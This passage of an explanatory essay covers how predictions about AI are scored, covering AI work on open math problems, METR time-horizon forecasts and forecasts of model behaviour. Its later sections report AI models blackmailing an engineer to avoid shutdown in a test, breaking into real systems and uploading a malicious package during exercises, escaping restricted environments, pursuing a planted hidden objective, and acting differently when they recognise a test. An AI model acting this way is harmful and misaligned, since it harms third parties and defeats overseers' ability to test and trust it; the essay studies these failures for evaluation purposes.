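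This was useful retrieval, because nobody else had matched these papers to the problems, but it was not evidence that GPT-5 could solve an open problem. Bloom's "open" labels were already unreliable before people used AI on the problems. Quanta Magazine reports that the labels of 111 problems changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these problems had been solved years earlier.

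AI has since solved some Erdős problems that do seem to have been open. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved in the months after October 2025. Most of this help was literature search, but in many cases a model combined known theorems into a new or better solution, often in conversation with a mathematician.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a question about factorials, the first Erdős problem that mathematicians recognised as solved by AI alone. KoishiChan, a user of Bloom's site, had often found that AI solutions that looked new were already in earlier papers, but found no such paper this time. As with new materials, nobody can prove that no earlier version exists.

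An earlier solution to a famous problem is much less likely to be overlooked, because many specialists would have heard of it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which dates from the 1940s. Erdős thought that the number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart, among *n* points in the plane, could grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with more pairs than that. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) notes that mathematicians have since verified a shorter version of the argument.

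### Questions with encrypted answers

First Proof, a project by eleven mathematicians, began in February 2026 with ten questions from the organisers' own research, which they had already answered. Each had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The organisers, rather than the predictor, sealed their work. They posted the proofs in encrypted form, published the questions, and released the key about a week later.

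Some of the ideas in the secret proofs were already public. One question came from Martin Hairer, who had earlier posted a short sketch of a proof on his homepage. ChatGPT found the sketch and wrongly cited it as a detailed proof. A model gave Tamara Kolda an answer that was better than her own because it needed less computation. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an older paper that the model had not cited. The organisers had also tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models before choosing ten, and both companies keep such queries for days or weeks.

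Nobody formally graded the attempts in this first round, and people disagreed about what counted as an AI solution. OpenAI thought at least five of its internal model's ten proofs were probably correct. It had initially been confident about a sixth, but dropped that claim after mathematicians examined the proof. OpenAI also said its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that looked promising. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, calls this a clear breach of the project's rules against human help. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules on how people used the questions. The round therefore can't show how many problems AI could solve alone.

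### Grading by referees

For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. They gave four systems the same ten problems, with 24 hours and no human input (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were *harnesses* (programs that call a model many times and check its work) built by university teams.

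Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. To separate minor from major errors, the organisers asked referees whether they would trust any expert to make the correction without checking it again themselves. They also told referees not to fail a correct proof for bad writing or missing citations.

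Seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil, a harness led from ETH Zurich, did best, though its score was slightly unclear even under these rules. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* says it got "six or seven" basically right, while First Proof's later comparison implies seven.

The organisers had tried candidate problems on several strong models and discarded two because their answers followed quickly from published work. Those models solved none of the ten that remained. The set was therefore probably harder for AI than a random sample of mathematicians' problems.

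The mathematicians who contributed the problems also described in advance what was new in their proofs, how the proofs worked and how hard they were to find. Readers can compare a model's solution with these expectations. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had recently proved an old conjecture that a paper strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, which is made by giving the strip a half twist and joining its ends. He gave First Proof a variant to which his theorem does not directly apply. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could adapt it fairly quickly, but that someone who did not know it might need years.

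Three systems solved Schwartz's problem, all by adapting his proof. Two even reused his point labels (B, T, D and H) without citing his paper. This was clearly a near-neighbour success, even though the problem's solution was completely secret. The referees said a journal would probably have rejected one of these solutions immediately for lack of attribution.

Other results are harder to explain by resemblance. A problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation had taken its authors four to five weeks. One system solved it with a different approach that impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth of MIT had solved in about two weeks, spending a third of his time on it. The time a person needed was evidently a poor guide to whether a model would succeed.

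### The third round

The organisers tested five systems in October 2026 on ten new problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. The scores below come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

| System | Built on | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several models, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | A single model | 7 |
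| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

For every problem, at least one system gave a correct solution. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36, according to First Proof (2026). A harness doesn't always help, since MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, did worse than the model alone.

The referees' scores ran from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could lose points. If a wrong proof loses as many points as a correct one gains, a system that assigns its proof a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. It should submit the proof only if *p* is above one half. Siege submitted nothing for five problems, so its three correct answers came from five attempts. This scoring rewards a system for recognising its own failures, which is useful to a mathematician who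 would otherwise have to check every proof.

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June. Some of that gain may come from easier problems, but First Proof did not rerun an unchanged June system as a baseline, so we can't tell how much. The scores are also imprecise because each is based on only ten problems. The 95% confidence interval is about 56% to almost 100% for a score of 9 out of 10, and about 35% to 93% for 7 out of 10.

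### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has no known proof that could have leaked into a model's training data, and a computer can check a new proof if someone writes it in a suitable language. Lean is the most widely used of these languages. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. Mathematicians have also built Mathlib, a shared Lean library of definitions and theorems.

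The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem that AI has helped to solve in this way. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part ½. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8, the first result to exclude a whole strip. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, produced with Claude, of the full hypothesis. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no written paper. Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

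The rule for judging such a proof existed before the proof was public. On 12 November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions that anyone should ask about an AI-written Lean proof. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes how the Lean community answered them within a day:

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by it? Alpöge had used the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts had examined many times.
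- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, though each needed about 100 gigabytes of memory.
- Does it prove that statement, with no altered definition or extra axiom hidden in the code? Checkers wrote the hypothesis in a separate file that used only Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved the same statement.
- Could an error in Lean's kernel have let a false proof through? Checkers exported the proof as a 61.6-gigabyte file and ran it through several kernels that different people had written. One of them, nanoda, accepted it in under 28 minutes.

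After these checks, the Lean community certified the proof. This verification is stronger than a referee can give, and it didn't require waiting for an event. It also almost entirely rules out luck, because a model can guess the answer to a yes/no question but not 17 million lines of valid reasoning.

A proof checker's kernel can confirm only the formal statement it is given, so Buzzard's question about the wording matters as much as the others. OpenAI's October result came from a release of 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer found that 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate (*On mass-produced math*, 2026). Four days after the release, however, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer describe as normal for new mathematics.

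### The failures that nobody reports

In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade, all with Lean certificates. It said each solution had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

The success rate can't be calculated because the number of problems OpenAI tried is missing. If OpenAI had tried only those ten problems, a mathematician could expect the model to solve the next similar one for $2,000. If it had tried 200 (an invented number), the success rate would be 5% and each solution would have cost up to $40,000. The ten checked proofs would be equally correct in both cases, but a reader needs the number of attempts to predict how the model will do on the next problem.

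OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems for its October release, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The release has results on 372 of them, or about 9%. But Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to only 63% of the 372, or about 234 problems, and solutions to special cases in another 27%. The rate of full solutions is therefore about 6% of the 4,000. This is remarkable for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, though Leech and colleagues note that it is well below the 45% OpenAI had announced earlier. Such rates depend heavily on who picks the problems.

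The research group Epoch AI fixed the list of problems in advance for its test, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Bloom selected 68 Erdős problems, and a model has to write a complete proof or disproof of each in Lean. Epoch AI gave five models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. The paper quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the bias the test is meant to remove: "Successes are announced and failures are not."

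OpenAI's October release included solutions to many of these 68 problems. The low scores are consistent with this because OpenAI used a stronger internal model, could spend more on each problem and did not need to produce every proof in Lean. The scores still indicate what mathematicians can expect from a public model on a fixed budget. The release also makes the problems less useful for testing later models, which may train on the solutions.

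### Human guidance and known techniques

Tao's *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) treats claims about AI's mathematical ability as a template with blanks for details such as the cost, the success rate and the amount of human supervision. The amount of supervision varied enormously in 2026. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI said most of its October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI published prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can check this claim for very few of them. The strip result about the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, so it may have needed much more work.

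Alpöge, an expert, guided Claude through months of repeated work to produce his proof. The proof is conclusive evidence that a specialist and a model together can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. It is much weaker evidence of what Claude could have done alone, and nobody can tell from the Lean code who contributed what. First Proof's last two rounds are far better evidence of what models can do without help, though on much smaller problems. Its organisers point out that a person had already chosen each question and the concepts needed to state it, which is often the harder part of research.

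An unsolved problem can closely resemble problems that mathematicians have already solved. Scientific American describes an OpenAI proof that combined methods people had already tried and "managed to squeeze a bit more out of them". MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggested to the magazine that a reputation for difficulty can discourage experts from trying a problem, so some "hard" problems may have had easy solutions all along. Leech and colleagues say that the paper on the zeta function describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But they also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

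Most human proofs use known methods, so using them does not make an AI's proof a near-neighbour success. Whether it is one depends on how much work remained after finding the closest solved problem. Schwartz's variant needed little more than a careful translation. In another June problem, the authors' key idea was to connect an inequality in probability to a conjecture about sums of numbers. ProofCouncil missed this connection and could not reach the authors' result, but it proved a different family of cases that the referees considered new. A system that only followed the nearest published argument would be unlikely to do this.

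According to China Science Daily, Lauren Williams, one of First Proof's organisers, thought the problems no system solved in June were further from published work in their subject and method of proof, and doubted that they were harder than the rest. If she is right, success rates should fall with distance from the literature, as they do for drug molecules in unfamiliar pockets. Three failures are too few to show this. First Proof could test it by asking authors to name the closest published result before any system sees the problem, and having referees rate how far the new proof has to go beyond that result.

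## Predictions of how a model will perform and behave after release

In the cases so far, a theory or a model made the predictions. People also predict how capable the next model will be and how it will behave once millions of people are using it. Developers rely on these predictions when they decide whether to release a model. Forecasters have published numerical predictions of capability since at least 2023, but their predictions about behaviour are seldom precise enough to score.

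### Forecasting GPT-4 from smaller models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its *loss* measures how badly it does this. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that used thousands of times less computing power. It fitted the smaller models' losses to the formula

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *c* is a floor that no amount of computing power can get below. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as *C* grows. Suppose the floor is 1.0, and the part of the loss above it halves with every hundredfold increase in computing power. If a run at one ten-thousandth of full scale has a loss of 1.8, the full run should reach 1.2.

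OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on internal company code that was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and the forecast was very accurate.

The company also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows an accurate prediction for one group and describes the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI published these predictions together with the results, so readers have to trust that it did not leave out any that failed.

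Loss is easier to predict than most test scores. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains why multiple-choice scores are especially difficult. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the most likely wrong answer 25%. A larger model might raise the right answer to 35% but the wrong one to 40%, and so get the question wrong. A forecaster therefore also has to predict how the probabilities of the wrong answers will change.

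### METR's time horizons

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can do, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds on half its attempts. To estimate it, METR times paid professionals on most of its tasks, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve relating success to task length.

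METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, March 2025) put the best model's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the horizon would have reached about seven hours (2^(20/7)) by November 2026, 20 months later. Instead, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours. To reach 27 hours in that time, the horizon would have to double every 4.2 months.

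The comparison is imperfect because the November figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks. METR had warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the old set. But results on the old set had already shown that the seven-month trend was too slow. In February 2026, METR used the old tasks to estimate the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, while the trend implied only three hours.

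Errors in timing the human professionals probably don't explain the miss either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that such errors could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The analysis could not test whether METR introduced a bias by hiring stronger people for the harder tasks.

Kwa and colleagues had noticed signs of faster growth in 2024, but the evidence was thin. Doubling every four months would have given 32 hours, much closer to what METR found. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months, and predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate was also 3.6 months, so growth had not slowed yet.

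A METR researcher who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a figure between about 15 and 40 hours. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6 a few weeks later, the researcher called this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast and far below the revised one. Neither forecast can be scored strictly, because both were about tasks like those in the old set, which had too few long tasks to measure such horizons.

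The trend is a worse guide to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a computer can check, and METR warns that real jobs are messier. It has started to include tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

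### Rare behaviour at a large scale

A developer might test a model on a thousand requests, see no dangerous answers, and release it to users who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small sample of requests how a model would behave on a much larger one. They first estimated each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A request that gets a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries looks safe in an ordinary test, but this method gives it an elicitation probability of 0.001.

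They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of requests. The table uses invented numbers to show the pattern they rely on.

| How rare the request is | Elicitation probability | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | −4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | −3 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.006 | −2.25 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.02 | −1.69 |

In this example, each tenfold increase in rarity multiplies the exponent by three-quarters. A developer who had tested 1,000 requests could predict that the worst of 100,000 would get a dangerous answer about 2% of the time. Jones and colleagues estimate the pattern from the ten riskiest requests in the sample and justify it with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a dataset.

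In the main test, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous substances. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the worst of up to 90,000 others would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fitted a standard bell curve to the whole sample. Underestimating the risk would give a developer false confidence, and the new method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

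The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific dangerous sentence to save computing time. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether a model would choose misaligned actions, such as resisting shutdown, in multiple-choice questions. The model answered under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model for its own product. In the important cases, no prompt in the sample had made the model favour the misaligned answer. The new method's forecast probabilities for these cases had an average error of 0.14, only slightly better than the baseline's 0.18. The researchers also warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect how it behaves in open-ended situations.

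All these experiments drew the small and large samples from the same source, but real users change what they ask as they learn what a model can do, and some deliberately look for weaknesses. The large samples were also at most a thousand times the size of the small ones, while a developer forecasting from a thousand requests to a billion would have to extrapolate by a factor of a million. If a whole type of request is missing from the sample, the forecast will not reveal it, just as the weather models trained without strong hurricanes gave no sign that stronger ones were possible. Jones and colleagues suggest taking the sample from past usage or a small public trial, which would make it more realistic but could still miss new uses.

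### Problems that nobody was looking for

Jones and colleagues' method works only if the developer already knows which behaviour to look for. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described a behaviour that few people would have thought to look for. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. As *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts, the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the prompts described as teaching material.

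Before publishing, the team gave other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising. This was a blind test of how well experts could predict the effects of training, and they did badly. But because they rated surprise instead of giving probabilities, nobody can calculate a Brier score or compare their accuracy with a baseline.

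Later experiments suggest that the experts' expectations were reasonable for many models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one attempt to reproduce the effect that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly the largest, and another that found misaligned answers well under 1% of the time. A useful forecast would have had to specify which models would show the effect and how often. Scoring it would also have been hard, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that results depend on which model judges the answers and on the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned.

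Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested in 2025 whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to do whatever it believed the automatic graders used in training would score highly, even if users would not want it. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the model had been trained. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included examining the model's internal activity, probing its behaviour and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, did not.

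In a real audit, nobody knows whether there is a problem, so a team that reports nothing may have missed something. Here the organisers had planted the objective, so they knew which teams were right. But the exercise used only one model and four teams, and the training data included documents about the graders' flaws. If a model developed an objective by accident, its training data might not contain such documents. The fourth team's failure is also a concern because outside evaluators often have the same limited access.

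### Training on the test

Developers can train a model to stop a bad behaviour that evaluators have found, but the training may also make the test a worse predictor. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from doing this. They could rule out contamination because the model's main training had ended before Anthropic published the scenario.

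Researchers generated many dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced the rate to about 3%. Neither approach reduced misbehaviour on separate automated audits, so the model had learned to behave well in situations like the test but not much beyond them.

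Training worked better with a different kind of example, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations reduced misbehaviour on the original test as much as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times as large, and the model also did better on an older version of the audits. This is good evidence that the training generalized, though the audits are also simulations and can't show how the model would behave with real users.

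Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, so a prediction of its general behaviour based on the blackmail rate would have been too optimistic.

### Tests that the model can recognise

In a double-blind drug trial, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is getting the drug. A test of a model's behaviour needs similar protection because, even if the evaluators do not know the answer, the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

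Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it thinks are real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine out of ten tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the rate after release.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is in a test. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them online.

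In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database with a password that one of them had leaked. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence otherwise.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise and ran it 150 times for each model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The test therefore can't show what the model would do in a situation it believed was real.

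The size of these rates is also hard to interpret. The program that ran the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic does not know how often similar conditions arise in real use. When Anthropic first searched its records of real exercises, it found six harmful runs among about 141,000 in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. This rate and the 82% describe similar behaviour in very different settings, and neither is an estimate of how often it would happen among ordinary users.

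Comparisons between the models also need caution, because Anthropic designed the simulation around an exercise that Mythos 5 had failed, so Mythos 5 was likely to look bad in it. The newer models may have weaknesses in situations that nobody has built a test for.

Replaying real records can make a test more realistic. Anthropic gave several models transcripts of the actual incidents, cut off just before a harmful step, and had them choose what to do next. Opus 5 declined to continue Mythos 5's attack every time, but it almost never declined in the transcript of an incident involving an internal research model. A single average would have hidden this difference. One weakness of the method is that the model has to continue from actions that a different model took.

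Anthropic also used the replays to measure how well models distinguish reality from a test. The systems in these two transcripts were real. When Anthropic asked just before the harmful step, Mythos 5.1 acknowledged this 65% and 79% of the time, while Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so at most 22%. Anthropic suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. If so, making tests more realistic will not be enough, because a model may also treat real situations as tests.

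### Which of Anthropic's claims could be scored

Anthropic says that its testing before release did not indicate that misbehaviour would be this severe. It had reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, but reporting a behaviour does not predict how severe it will become.

The easiest claim to score was the exercise instructions' claim that the models had no internet access. Anyone could have checked it by trying to load a web page from inside the exercise.

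Anthropic also claimed that Mythos 5's scores on alignment tests were generally comparable to those of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises that taught the model to accept failure on impossible tasks. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. After the incidents, it built a new test of *biased reasoning*, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. On a scale where 1 is best and 10 is worst, Mythos Preview averaged about 2.4 and Mythos 5 about 4. If Anthropic had predicted before release that the two models would do equally well on a new alignment test, this result would have counted against the prediction.

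In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. If that explanation was right, stronger evidence that the targets were real should have stopped the attacks. Anthropic later tested this prediction by editing the transcripts to make the situation look more real. The edits had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew the explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

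For Claude Opus 4.7, the same kind of experiment pointed to a different cause. The model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It acted against the target in 69% of replays, and in 67% when researchers added evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was forbidden reduced the rate to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

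A separate incident suggests that the faulty set-up was not the only problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions.

In its September assessment, Anthropic makes a new prediction that such behaviour is "unlikely to arise in ordinary use". Its own results give some reason to doubt this. In simulated programming tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, Mythos 5 tried to escape its restricted environment in 59% of runs, although Anthropic had designed these tasks so that the model could not finish them without escaping. Nobody can score the prediction as worded, because "unlikely" could mean one case in a hundred or one in a billion.

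### What a scorable claim contains

A claim about a model's behaviour can be scored if it specifies the behaviour, the setting, the rate, the time window and who will do the scoring. The table, whose figures are invented, shows how a developer could rewrite Anthropic's prediction in this form.

| Part of the claim | Scorable version |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model enters a computer system that the user has no permission to access |
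| Setting | Programming sessions with internet access and the normal safeguards switched on |
| Rate | Fewer than 1 session in 100,000 |
| Time window | The first six months after release |
| Scorer | An outside organisation that examines a random sample of sessions |

To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, the scorer would have to examine about 300,000 sessions without finding a case. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding no cases in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. By the same rule, 150 sessions without a case would only support a rate below 2%.

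No one can read that many sessions, so the scorer would need software to search them, and software can miss cases. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents. Its second search covered about 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. A scorer could estimate the miss rate by planting known cases and counting how many the software misses.

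The scorer also needs access to the evidence and freedom to publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check the conclusion. METR is also investigating the cybersecurity incidents, under an agreement that allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with it.

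### Failures too rare to wait for

Scoring forecasts works best for events that happen often. The most serious failures, such as a model helping someone release a biological weapon, might happen only once, and nobody should wait for one in order to check a forecast.

Developers could instead score predictions about milder versions of the same behaviour, which are common enough to count. This assumes that models that show more of the mild behaviour also show more of the severe behaviour, and Anthropic's data give little support for that. Anthropic's software flagged mild biased reasoning in 2.0% of Mythos 5's late training episodes, compared with 2.7% for Opus 5 and 2.5% for Mythos 5.1, yet Mythos 5 behaved far worse than the others in the simulated exercise.

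Jones and colleagues' method also avoids waiting, but does so by estimating the chance of a failure before it happens. They suggest that developers could keep updating the forecast after release and use it to judge how much longer they can safely run the model. This is most useful for failures that depend on one unlucky request among many, and less useful for those that depend on a new situation, such as an exercise that no model could solve and that someone had accidentally connected to the internet.

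Researchers can also create the failure deliberately, as Marks and colleagues did, and check whether a test detects it. Anthropic did something similar with a simplified simulation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat on tasks carried it out in 38% of runs. Because the simulation can reveal at least one kind of misaligned model, the result for the released models is more informative.

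A record of scored predictions would be useful even if it never included the worst failure. If a developer's forecasts about ordinary misbehaviour were often wrong, there would be little reason to trust its forecasts about catastrophic misbehaviour. A good record would be weaker evidence that the developer could be trusted, because it would come from situations where less was at stake. It would be least useful for a model that behaved well until it had a chance to do serious harm, because every prediction of good behaviour would come true until then.
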